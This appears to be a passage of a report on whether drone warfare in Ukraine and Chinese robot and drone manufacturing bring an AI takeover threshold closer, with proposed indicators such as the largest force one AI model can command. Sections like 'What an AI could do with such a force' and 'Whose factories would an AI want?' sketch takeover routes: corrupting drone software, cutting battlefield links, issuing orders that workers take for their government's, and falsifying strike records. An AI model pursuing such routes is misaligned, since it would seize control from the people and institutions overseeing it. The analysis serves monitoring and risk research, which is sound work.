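Officials and analysts give figures between 60% and 95% for drones' share of the fighting, but they are counting different things. The National Security and Defense Council says that FPV drones alone cause 60% of Russian losses. OSW attributes 70–80% of Russian casualties, and nearly 85% of the targets destroyed at the front, to drones of all types. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in September 2026 that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes. A strike can miss or hit an empty truck, so his figure could be correct even if artillery and mines caused a quarter of the casualties.

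The Ukrainian numbers come from videos of hits, which crews upload to Delta, the army's battlefield software, and Brave1 checks, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). This is much more reliable than taking a unit's word for it, but it favours weapons whose hits are easy to film. Mines have no cameras, and gunners depend on a drone to see where their shells land. Units also earn points for verified hits, which they can exchange for equipment, so they have a reason to claim a vehicle that a mine had already stopped. Two crews may also hit the same wounded soldier, who could then be counted twice.

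The ministry counts over 320,000 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded by drones between January and mid-November 2026, or about 1,000 a day. Ukraine's General Staff claimed 1,970 Russian casualties from all causes for one day in November, which would put the drone share at about half. A single day is weak evidence, and the General Staff may count lighter wounds, but the comparison is a reason not to treat 80% as a measurement. Drones are almost certainly the deadliest weapon in this war, but their exact share of casualties is uncertain.

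### What an AI could do with such a force

Ukraine's drones would hardly matter to an AI that could win with an engineered disease. Tricking their crews, as U3 tricks a warship in Clymer's story, would be harder than it looks, because an FPV pilot sees his target through the camera until the last seconds. The officers who fired on the school in Minab never saw the children. A false position in Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, would therefore waste a drone more often than it would kill the wrong people. Long-range drones that look for their own targets lack this protection.

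Even an AI that needed to control only part of the forces would find these drones hard to capture. Ukraine's drone forces fly over 250 models from many companies, so a single stolen password or faulty update would not compromise them all. A person also has to arm and launch each drone and choose its target before the guidance module takes over, and the module's small image-recognition program can't plan anything. An AI that corrupted the software for many modules could make drones miss or turn them against friendly vehicles, but it couldn't make them take off.

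An AI could more easily stop people from fighting. An army that relies on drones for most of its hits would lose much of its firepower if its radio links or Delta failed. In the Lanchester calculation, this would reduce the share of opposing units that fight. Crews that control their drones by cable, or that built their own drones, could keep flying without Delta, though they would have trouble finding targets. Adopting drones can therefore make an army more vulnerable to an AI even if none of the drones is autonomous.

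Some analysts think an AI could take over by force only if machines did most of the fighting. Whether Ukraine's drones already do so depends on what one counts. Drones deliver most of the explosives that hit Russian targets, but people do nearly all the work of finding and choosing targets and of arming and flying the drones. If one operator could supervise 20 drones that found their own targets, Ukraine would need far fewer pilots for the same number of strikes, but just as many people to prepare and launch the drones.

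Ukraine has shown how fast people can expand production of a simple machine without advanced AI. Seven million drones a year is about 580,000 a month, more than half the rate at which factories make robots in AI 2027. But these drones can't build anything, and many of their parts come from China. If the workers who assemble them stopped, a brigade that used 2,500 FPV drones a month would run out within weeks unless it had a large stockpile.

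## How much larger is China's capacity to build drones and robots?

Ukraine assembles millions of drones, largely from Chinese parts. China also installs more factory robots each year than all other countries combined, so it is the obvious place to look for an industrial base that might one day run without people. But its factories employ so many people that it has fewer robots per worker than the United States or Europe.

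### Robots in factories

The best data come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), whose members include robot makers. It counts industrial robots, which are mostly arms that weld, lift or assemble things in a fixed place. Factories in China installed 354,000 of them in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That was 59% of the world total and about nine times as many as American factories installed. The European Union installed 60,500, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*, so China installed more than three times as many as the United States and the EU together.

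| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 | 60,500 |
| Industrial robots in use | 2,027,000 (2024) | About 390,000 (2024) | 712,000 (2025) |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 | 166 | 307 | 231 |
| Crude steel, 2024 | About 1,000 million tonnes | About 80 million tonnes | About 130 million tonnes |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | About 10,000 TWh | About 4,400 TWh | About 2,700 TWh |

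The figure for China's robot stock comes from China Daily (2025). The American figure is calculated from the country's robot density and a manufacturing workforce of about 12.8 million.

The IFR once put China's robot density at 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, higher than Germany's. Demaitre (2026), in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*, explains that the figure fell to 166 after China's statistics bureau updated its labour data. Germany has 449 and South Korea 1,220. Dividing China's robots by the new density gives about 122 million manufacturing workers, or 60 per robot, compared with 33 in the United States. China has the most robots because it has so much industry, but a typical Chinese factory still relies more on people than a typical American one.

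China's stock of robots is also growing slowly compared with the takeover scenarios. The world's stock rose 9% in 2025 to nearly 5.08 million, a rate that doubles it every eight years. Factories added 603,000 new robots, which implies that they scrapped about 4% of the old ones. If Chinese factories scrapped the same share, China's stock grew by 13% or 14% and would double in about five and a half years at that rate. Davidson and Hadshar expect a robot economy to begin with a doubling time of about a year. *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (Popa, 2026) reports that the IFR expects the Chinese market to grow only 5–10% a year until 2029.

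Electronics firms in China bought the most robots, 96,400, according to Popa's breakdown by industry. Makers of metal goods and machinery installed 78,700, up 44%. They are the most relevant buyers for a self-enlarging economy, since some of them produce the machines that other factories need. Chinese brands supplied 55% of all the robots installed in China, a slightly smaller share than the year before. Some foreign brands build their robots in China, but the country still depends partly on foreign designs.

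### Humanoids

An industrial arm bolted to the floor can't move to another job, so the scenarios rely more on general-purpose robots such as humanoids. Estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The lowest is from the research firm Smart Analytics Global (cited in WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), and the highest is from Zhang Feng, who heads a Chinese industry body (cited in Liao, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Two other research firms, Counterpoint (cited in The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026) and IDC (cited in TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026), give estimates in between.

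| Estimate for January to June 2026 | Humanoids shipped worldwide | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | Over 97% |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | 86% for the top five companies, all Chinese |
| IDC | About 24,400 (calculated from China's 19,000) | 77.9% |
| Zhang Feng | About 41,000 (calculated from China's 40,000) | 97% |

A total of about 20,000 to 25,000 seems most likely, because the three research firms roughly agree on it and Zhang has a reason to prefer a large number. He may also count smaller or simpler machines. China's exact share is harder to determine, but even the lowest estimate is more than three quarters of the market.

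Definitions affect the 2025 count even more. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* counts only about 7,000 humanoids sold that year, less than half of Denain and Rivière's estimate. It includes only robots taller than 140 cm that companies sold for commercial and professional use. It excludes consumer and military models, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

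Many of those 7,000 did no productive work. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, said the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data to train AI models. Carmakers were testing at most a few dozen per plant, and most humanoids in use still did specialised jobs, often with a person controlling them remotely. This may be changing. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments in early 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier, though "commercial" could include robots that greet customers in shopping centres.

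The IFR does not expect humanoids to become universal factory helpers in the near or medium term (*China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of National Strategy*). It is not a neutral judge, because its members sell the robot arms that humanoids would replace, and its president is also a vice president at Teradyne Robotics, which makes such arms. It is probably right about today's humanoids, but whether it is right about the next five years depends largely on how quickly AI improves their software.

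Shipments have doubled about every six months since the first half of 2025, when Smart Analytics Global counted 5,100. It expects 60,000 in 2026 and half a million in 2030. Bank of America expects 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. To reach 90,000, companies would have to ship about three times as many in the second half of 2026 as in the first. In both forecasts, growth then slows to a doubling every 13 to 16 months. Even Bank of America's figure for 2030 is only what the factories in AI 2027 make in about five weeks at the end of 2028.

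### Civilian drones

China's lead in drones is larger. DJI, a Shenzhen company, has over 90% of the world's consumer drone market, nearly 70% of the whole drone sector and close to 80% of the American commercial market, according to *Commercial Drones* (2025), an analysis by the American think tank SCSP. Consumer drones are mostly used for taking pictures, while commercial ones are used for jobs like inspecting bridges, surveying land or spraying crops.

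China's annual drone output is much harder to determine. China Daily's *China's low-altitude equipment sector grows fast during 2021-25* (2026) gives the industry ministry's count of 1,081 registered makers and over 5.29 million registered drones at the end of 2025. Datenna's *Civilian Skies Military Ties* (2026) puts the country's fleet at 3.29 million or more. The fleet may be smaller than the registered total because many registered drones have crashed or gone abroad. Neither figure is annual output. The head of the statistics bureau said that drone output grew 37.3% in 2025, according to Seetao's *Drone production surges by 37.3%, leading a new wave in the industry* (2026), but calculating the number made would also require the 2024 total.

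China exported 3.25 million drones in the first eleven months of 2024 for $1.944 billion, or about $600 each, according to Airmobi's *Skyeye 5000 on the 2025 Shenzhen UAV Expo*. This is the most useful figure, but it comes from a drone company's blog, which is a weak source. If it is right, China exported more drones in those months than the 2.2 million Ukraine made in all of 2024, but only about half as many as Ukraine planned to make in 2026. The United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a Bloomberg estimate that Euromaidan Press cites.

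### Who makes the motors?

A drone built in Ukraine may have only its frame and software made there. Euromaidan Press cites a Ukrainian research institute's estimate that domestic companies meet 70% of the need for control-link systems and 55% for analogue video transmitters, but only 25% for flight controllers (the small computers that keep a drone stable) and 14% for thermal cameras and electric motors. If Ukraine built seven million drones with four motors each and domestic companies still supplied 14% of the motors, it would have to import about 24 million, presumably most of them from China.

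American and European companies have the same problem with batteries and magnets. China makes more than three quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. The International Energy Agency put China's share of sintered permanent magnets, the strong kind used in drone motors and robot joints, at 94% in 2024. Mining rare earths elsewhere would not be enough to replace China's magnets, because China also refines most of the world's supply and has the factories that turn it into magnets.

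Beijing has used this position several times. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, the largest American maker of small drones, which had sold some to Taiwan. Skydio lost its only battery supplier and had to ration customers to one battery per drone for months. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Elon Musk told investors that this was affecting Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets wouldn't go into weapons. China announced much wider controls that October, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met. Zelensky said in 2025 that China had stopped selling DJI's Mavic drones to Ukraine while Russia could still get them. China denied this.

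So far these restrictions have made Western drones slower and more expensive to build without stopping production, and they have given governments a reason to pay for domestic factories. The American ban on Chinese parts in military drones has similar effects, and Drone Dominance's late deliveries show that adjusting is slow. A complete Chinese embargo would be far more serious, but China has not imposed one.

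### China's military drones

Outsiders know much less about the drones of China's armed forces, because Beijing doesn't publish its orders. In early 2025, defence news sites reported that state-owned Poly Technologies had an order for almost a million one-way attack drones, for delivery by 2026. No public contract confirms this. An order that large is plausible for an industry of this size, but it would equal only about two months of Ukraine's output at the rate planned for 2026.

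The swarm tests are better documented because the developers wanted publicity. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and in 2020 it launched a swarm of loitering munitions from tubes on a truck. In early 2026 state television reported that a single soldier could supervise more than 200 drones. That is more than ten times as many as in the example of one operator and 20 drones, and if it worked in combat, a drone force like Ukraine's could do without most of its pilots. But these were demonstrations, with no enemy jamming the links or shooting back.

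Armed ground robots are at a similar stage. After the robot dog in Cambodia, China showed heavier "robot wolves" and very large undersea drones at its military parade in September 2025. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it lacks records like Ukraine's of how often such machines break down or miss.

The line between China's civilian and military drone industries is also unclear. Datenna's report covers the military ties of Chinese civilian drone companies, and the Pentagon lists DJI as a Chinese military company. DJI denies this and says it doesn't make military products, but soldiers on both sides of the war in Ukraine have flown its drones.

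### Factories that run in the dark

A "dark factory" needs no lighting because nobody works on the production floor. The best-known Chinese example is Xiaomi's phone plant in Beijing, which can make about ten million phones a year. The company's founder, Lei Jun, said in 2024 that machines did all the key steps around the clock. People may still do other steps, and the chips and screens come from other companies' factories.

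An older plant shows more clearly what happens to the workers. In 2015 the People's Daily reported that Changying Precision Technology, which makes phone parts in Dongguan, had replaced most of its staff with robots and cut the workforce from 650 to 60. It still needed those 60 people, some to check the production lines and others to monitor the computer system that controlled them. The share of defective parts fell from over 25% to under 5%, and monthly output per worker rose from about 8,000 pieces to 21,000. Those figures imply that total output fell by three quarters, from about 5.2 million pieces a month to 1.3 million, so either the newspaper mixed up its numbers or the factory got much smaller as well as more automated.

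The closest thing to robots that copy themselves is a plant near Mount Fuji in Japan, which the robot maker Fanuc has run since 2001. Robots there assemble about 50 other robots a day and can work unattended for up to 30 days. The plant is a useful check on the idea of an industrial explosion, because robots have been building robots for a quarter of a century and the world's stock still takes eight years to double. The limits on growth were evidently outside assembly, since suppliers had to make the castings and electronics, and factories bought only as many arms as they had suitable jobs for. Davidson and Hadshar could reply that demand would be nearly unlimited for a robot that could do any job. That is a good answer on demand, but it doesn't address the limit from suppliers, which Binder's calculation includes only by assuming that robots do all the suppliers' work too.

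People also do the most important maintenance in all these plants. They design and install the line, replace worn parts, and rebuild the line when the product changes, which a phone factory has to do for every new model. The 30 days at Fanuc are therefore a better measure of how long a very good factory can run without people than whether it runs with the lights off.

### Turning civilian drones into weapons

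The export figure allows a rough estimate of how many weapons China's civilian drone industry could make if the government ordered it to. The estimate assumes that exports grew as fast in 2025 as total output did, and that half of the drones could carry a kilogram of explosive.

| Step | Drones a year |
|---|---|
| Exports in 2024, extended from eleven months to twelve | 3.5 million |
| After growth of 37.3% | 4.9 million |
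| Half are large enough to carry a kilogram | 2.4 million |

That is about 200,000 a month, 80 times as many as Drone Dominance received in mid-2026 and about a third of what Ukraine planned. It leaves out extra shifts, new factories and the drones that China sells at home, so the real figure could be several times higher. It could also be lower, since the exports average $600 each and many may be toys.

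Farm drones are fewer but can carry much more. DJI Agriculture claims that over 320,000 agricultural drones were operating in China (Shenzhen Government Online, *DJI Agriculture reports strong 2025 performance*, 2025). If the army took a quarter of them and each carried 20 kilograms, they could drop 1,600 tonnes in one flight, the same load as 50 B-52 bombers. But the drones fly slowly and only for a few kilometres, so many would be shot down, whereas the bombers could attack repeatedly from a base thousands of kilometres away.

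Guidance would be a bigger problem than explosives in turning 200,000 consumer drones a month into weapons. Consumer drones use radio bands that every army knows how to jam, so most would need a fibre-optic cable or a terminal guidance module, and the factories that make those would have to grow as well. At a kilogram each, the drones would need 200 tonnes of explosives a month, about what goes into 20,000 to 30,000 large artillery shells. Each drone would also need a detonator and somebody to attach it safely.

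The number of trained crews would limit how many drones China could launch at once more than how many it could use over time. If crews of three to six people flew ten missions a day, as in the estimate for Ukraine, 2,000 to 4,000 people could use each month's output of 200,000 drones as it arrived. Launching all 200,000 in one day would take 60,000 to 120,000 people. The crews would also need skill to hit their targets. At the hit rates reported in Ukraine, 200,000 drones would score 40,000 to 100,000 hits.

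### Whose factories would an AI want?

If a misaligned AI needed an industrial base, China's would be the most useful one to control. China has about five times as many industrial robots as the United States and installs nine times as many each year, which is close to romeo's revised guess that China will have four to ten times as many robots. China also makes the magnets, motors and batteries that new robots need. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth.

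But this capacity depends on 122 million manufacturing workers as well as on the machines. If they all stopped work, the robots would run for between a few hours and Fanuc's 30 days. By Cotra's definitions, output without people would still be zero, or too close to zero to matter. More robots of the present kind would not change that, because a robot that welds car doors, for example, can't replace its own gearbox.

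An AI could use the factories without automating them, as long as the people in them thought its orders came from their government or employer. If the AI only had to win quickly, a Chinese drone industry staffed by humans might be enough, and its 80-fold lead over Drone Dominance would be a very large advantage. The advantage would be much smaller if the AI planned to kill those workers.

China also lags in making the chips an AI would run on. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, which is not allowed to sell its best machines to China. China can make chips that run AI less efficiently, so this handicap would shrink with time. An AI that controlled only China could build millions of drones but would struggle to replace its best computers as they wore out. An AI that controlled only America would have the computers, but very few of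 its factories could make motors without Chinese magnets.

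## Which measurements would show a threshold coming closer?

China has about five times as many industrial robots as the United States, but only about half as many per factory worker. Whether an automation threshold seems near also depends on what we count and what we divide it by.

If Yudkowsky and Bostrom are right, no measure of military automation would help, because the AI they describe could strike while people still ran every weapon. Such measures are useful if an AI would need to control part of a force, most of it, or an industry that can sustain itself. The table lists two suggested measures for each of the five functions. Their definitions are illustrations, not official statistics, though some of the raw data exist.

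| Function | Indicator | How to compute it | What is public now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Machine-chosen strikes | Attacks in which no person picked the particular target ÷ all attacks | Ukraine's monthly totals of verified hits, without who chose the target |
| Weapons | People per uncrewed system | People at work on the systems in a day ÷ average number in action at once | Occasional figures, such as 168 for a Predator in 2011 |
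| Command | Largest single permission | Weapons that would obey one AI model with no person confirming ÷ all weapons in the force | Nothing |
| Command | Catch rate | Planted false targets that officers reject ÷ false targets planted | Nothing |
| Supply and maintenance | Robots' share of resupply | Tonnes × kilometres that uncrewed vehicles carry ÷ tonnes × kilometres in total | Ukraine's monthly count of robot missions |
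| Supply and maintenance | Repairs without people | Repairs that machines complete alone ÷ all repairs | Nothing |
| Manufacturing | Days without staff | Days until output halves after everyone stops work, including suppliers | Occasional company claims |
| Manufacturing | Doubling time of robot output | Months between two counts ÷ log₂(later count ÷ earlier count) | Market researchers' estimates; yearly IFR reports |
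| Control of ground and people | Days between visits | Days that machines hold a position ÷ visits by people to service them | Individual units' claims |
| Control of ground and people | Custody without guards | People whom machines detain with no soldier or police officer present ÷ all people detained | Nothing |

### How the counts can mislead

It is often hard to say whether a person picked a target. A strike with terminal guidance counts as human-chosen if an operator marked the target. Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 is less clear. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* recounts how Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks to places near Russian air bases. Ukraine said that some of the drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and had warheads that would go off automatically once they detected their targets. People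 had chosen the bases, but perhaps not each aircraft. If a ministry counted every strike inside a chosen area as human-chosen, the indicator would stay near zero even as drones chose more of the targets.

A video of a hit doesn't show whether a person or software picked the target, so crews would have to report that themselves, and they would have legal reasons to say a person did.

Automation of command needs more than one measure because software can direct a war without formal authority. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry presented SPECTR, an AI system that predicts Russian moves and drafts options for commanders. Several units are testing it, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. If commanders accepted nearly all its suggestions, its lack of authority would hardly matter. But a high acceptance rate could also mean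 that the suggestions were good, so a better test is to plant errors and see whether commanders catch them. Airport security software tests screeners in a similar way by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images. An army would have to do this in exercises, where officers who expect a test may look harder than they would in a war.

The best public series on supply is the Ukrainian ministry's count of ground-robot missions. The monthly totals in *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) count trips rather than weight, and there seems to be no figure for how much soldiers and trucks carried in the same months. The published shares come from commanders, one of whom says that robots handled about 80% of the Third Army Corps' frontline deliveries (EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026)). London Loves Business'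 *The machines taking the bullets* (2026) notes that another unit, Artan, reported moving 41 tonnes over the summer without giving the number of robots or trips. Units also earn points for each successful mission, so they may prefer two half-empty trips to one full one.

The point in the supply chain where the count begins matters even more. Mykhailo Fedorov, as defence minister, wanted robots to do 100% of frontline logistics, according to News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026). Ukraine could reach that goal while people still drove every truck from the factory to the depot. Farr (2026), in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*, suggests measuring the hours of human exposure that robots avoid. That is a sensible measure of soldiers' safety, but a robot could do well on it while needing as many people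 as a pickup truck, if they all worked sheltered from attack.

The number of days a factory can run without staff is harder to inflate than the share of a robot's parts that other robots make. That share could reach 95% while output without people was still zero, because the line stops if nobody does the last 5%. Cotra doubts that anyone will notice when AI first becomes barely able to do AI research alone, since nobody would hand over the work that early. Factory owners would probably also not notice when a factory could first run without people, unless they sent everyone home to test it. Few would volunteer to do this, but a government could require such a test as part of its pandemic planning.

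The doubling time depends on which machines count as robots. Denain and Rivière's estimates for 2025 total about 50 million. Two thirds are wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, and their output doubles every three and a half years. Humanoids are 0.03% of the total and double every six months, so a single total would hide them. But the humanoid trend starts from a small base, and Denain and Rivière treat its extension to 2031, about 75 million humanoids a year, as speculative. They think four-legged robots are a better guide. Companies made about 81,000 of these in 2025, mostly for inspection, security and surveillance, and output doubles every ten months.

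A count of robots meant to track takeover risk should probably include only those that can move around, handle objects well and run on a general AI model. Vermeer and his co-authors at RAND worry about that combination and found no straightforward regulation that would limit it.

The measures of ground control are the crudest. The Ukrainian robot that held a position for 45 days needed about 22 visits, or one every two days, but a robot in a quiet sector would go much longer between visits. The Russians who surrendered to ground robots might count towards the custody indicator, although they gave up willingly.

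### People per drone, worked through

An army can divide its people by the drones it owns, the drones it launches or the drones in the air at one moment. The last of these is the most comparable with the Predator's 168 people:

people per drone in the air = people at work in a day ÷ (missions a day × hours per mission ÷ 24).

Suppose drones flew all of the 60,000 missions a day that Ukrainian units reported in September 2026, and each mission lasted half an hour. Then 60,000 × 0.5 ÷ 24 = 1,250 drones were in the air on average. If each crew flew ten missions a day, there were about 6,000 crews. With four people in each crew (a pilot, an observer, an engineer and a commander), that is 24,000 people, or about 19 per drone in the air.

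The same force has 0.4 people per drone launched that day, but only about 0.003 per drone if its size is divided by the seven million drones Ukraine planned to build in 2026. A ministry could halve the second figure by buying twice as many drones and leaving them in storage.

| Change | People at work in a day | People per drone in the air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24,000 | 19 |
| One pilot flies ten drones | 18,600 | 15 |
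| Software replaces the pilot, the observer and the commander | 6,000 | 4.8 |
| Each engineer also prepares 25 drones a day, up from ten | 2,400 | 1.9 |

Software alone could therefore cut the figure by a factor of four at most, because somebody still has to attach the explosive and put the drone outside. A tenfold fall would mean that people had become much faster at this manual work, or that machines had started to do it. That would be much more worrying than a fourfold fall, which a software update might achieve. The trend is more reliable than the individual numbers, because if missions lasted 15 minutes, every number in the last column would double but the ratios would stay the same.

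A total of 2,400 crew members would be in the range, in the thousands, where Cotra thinks coerced workers or willing defectors become a serious danger. However, the industry that builds Ukraine's drones had at least 20,000 workers in 2025. If that number didn't change, the total of crews and factory workers would fall by only about half, from 44,000 to 22,400. An AI that had seized a large stockpile of drones could do without the factory workers for a while.

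Ukraine doesn't publish how many crews it has. A ground-robot commander quoted by News Anyway says that robots make it possible to coordinate the work with fewer soldiers. That is plausible, but only a regular headcount would show how many fewer.

### Drone counts, budgets and permission

Headline figures for drones are weak indicators because they can rise without software taking over any more of the work from people. Thomas reported Fedorov's claim that drones account for 95% of strikes, which could be true whether people or software chose every target. Production also rises when the enemy shoots down more drones. Contracts are hard to count too. News Anyway says that Ukraine contracted 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, but in late August the ministry's figure for the year so far was just over 22,000.

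Budgets are an even less direct measure of automation. Congress may never grant most of what the Pentagon requested for DAWG, and much of the money in such budgets pays for training and repairs that people do. But since funding usually comes a year or more before the machines, a large appropriation can show where to look next.

Permission to command may matter more than any of this. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones, 2,000 from each of five companies, and a person must approve every attack. If the army drops that requirement for one company's drones and lets an AI model direct them, the largest share of drones that any one model can command without human approval rises from zero to 20%. This could happen in an afternoon, with no new drones and no change in budget. In the Lanchester calculation, a share of that size can be enough to win. Forethought's warning about suppliers that share one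 company's AI applies here too, so an inspector should count weapons by AI model, not by manufacturer.

Permission to command weapons is an incomplete measure, because an AI that could hack drones wouldn't need it, and an AI with permission to command drones in crates controls nothing until somebody unpacks them. But a new factory takes months to build, so hardware gives some warning, while an order granting permission can take effect the same day. In an article by Rodriguez, Paul Scharre calls human control over warfare "absolutely essential" to a safe transition to more powerful AI. The largest force that any one AI has permission to command is a fairly direct measure of how much of that control an army has given up.

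### What Cotra and Lee would watch

In Asterisk, Clara Collier asked Cotra and Lee what would tell them, over the next two to three years, whether Cotra's ten-year forecast was on track. Cotra wanted graphs of how robot hands are improving and how fast companies are making humanoids. She also wanted to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million, because a hand that nobody can build is a much bigger obstacle than one that is still too expensive. She would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer if general-purpose robot software stopped improving.

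Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, what they can do and especially what they cost to buy and repair. He said that a rapid rise in their numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were mediocre.

If specialised machines take over most factory work in the next three years while humanoids remain rare, Lee would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count it as progress towards self-sufficiency, although she accepts that the last step might need humanoids. Lee's reading better reflects what an AI could do without people, at least until machines can finish a job alone, while Cotra's better reflects how many people the AI would have to control.

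Cotra's most ambitious proposal is to map the whole AI supply chain, beginning with how automated TSMC's chip factories and the power industry are now. She would use the map to estimate how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and track that number over time. Her starting point is a rough guess that tens of millions of people are still necessary. The map would leave out weapons and permission to use them, because she designed it to show whether AIs could survive without people. It would also give no warning of the other route she considers, in which a superintelligent AI develops tiny self-copying machines.

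*We Don't Even Measure National Robotic Labor Capacity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes counting the hours that robots work by multiplying the number of robots by their yearly hours and a "task factor". In its example, a million robots working 6,000 hours each with a factor of 0.8 do 4.8 billion hours of work, equal to about 2.5 million full-time workers. On the same assumptions, China's two million industrial robots would equal about five million workers, or 4% of its manufacturing workforce. The index would be easy to compare with labour statistics, but it would include hours in which the robots depend on people, and someone has to guess the task factor.

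### Monitors of weapons and AI models

Existing efforts to monitor autonomous weapons mostly follow news and diplomacy. For example, one entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026), records a diplomatic agreement in Geneva, with a summary written by AI. More such entries could therefore mean more talks or more press coverage, with no change in the weapons.

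The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI reviews the governance of autonomous weapons and military AI in its yearbook, including talks at the United Nations. These talks can indicate which rules states might accept, but not how many weapons choose their own targets. The countries with the most to report may also be the least willing to report it. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States all refused to sign a declaration on military AI in February 2026.

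OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous abilities, chiefly hacking, automating AI research, and helping with biological or chemical weapons, and specify the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. Tests for these abilities matter most if an AI can win without any military automation. They are much less useful if a takeover requires some automation, because they measure what a model can do and not which weapons an army has connected to it. An army could still give control of a drone fleet to a model that fell short of every threshold.

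Treaty proposals tend to rely on measuring computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the FLOP developers may use in training and have inspectors track AI chips to catch cheating. If these limits prevented superintelligence, military automation would matter much less, but they would do little about an AI that already existed.

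### Plan A's limit on robots

The most detailed limit on robots comes from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. Its *AI 2040* introduces Plan A, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. It puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

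Countries in the agreement would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that the other side can monitor, and would cap growth in robot production at fourfold a year. A LessWrong review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes an American cap of 80 million robots in 2032 and a price of about $200,000 for a permit to own one.

That cap is loose, because fourfold growth a year is as fast as humanoid output has been growing from its tiny base. If the American cap grew at that rate, it would reach 320 million robots in 2033, about twice the 164 million needed to occupy the whole world under the planners' ratio. The limit might slow an industrial explosion, but most of the protection against a takeover would have to come from monitoring the zones. According to the review, the cap will probably be the hardest part of the agreement to negotiate. The two countries would disagree about what counts as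 a robot, and about whether to set the caps by population or by the number of robots each already owns.

Chips are much easier to monitor than drones, since only a few factories make them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. Nobody could track down Ukraine's drones that thoroughly, since volunteers build some of them at home. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that robot armies commanded by a superintelligence would eventually hold the real power, so monitoring chips would not directly track the machines that would do the fighting.

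Plan A would eventually raise the largest single permission on purpose. Around 2040, once researchers are very certain that AIs share human values, governments would give AIs the final say over nuclear weapons so that nobody could launch the missiles in a coup. The indicator would rise whether or not the researchers were right about the AIs, so an inspector who saw only the indicator could not tell a safe handover from a disaster.

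A measurement is also of little use if nobody has agreed what to do when it crosses a threshold. Plan A lets each side destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement collapses. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements before that point, and suggests that this could lead to repeated crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### What secrecy hides

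Governments hide the most useful numbers, including Replicator's deliveries and China's drone orders. Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, the Ukrainian air force's deputy commander for air defence, believes Russia uses AI to plan its raids, partly because the waves of drones against Odesa would be hard to coordinate without automation. But according to Adevărul, he told reporters that the extent of this use is difficult to assess.

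Satellite images can show a new factory or a row of launchers, but not whether software is allowed to fire weapons on its own. Outsiders would have to infer that from how fast a force reacts, or rely on leaks and on inspectors with access to the software. Inspectors might learn the current rules, but a secret update could change them the next day.

An AI might also falsify the records. If it controlled the database in which crews log their strikes, it could record that an officer had approved every target. Crude indicators that people can check by hand are therefore more useful than they seem. A government can count the people who walk into a depot each morning, or send them home for a week and see what still works.
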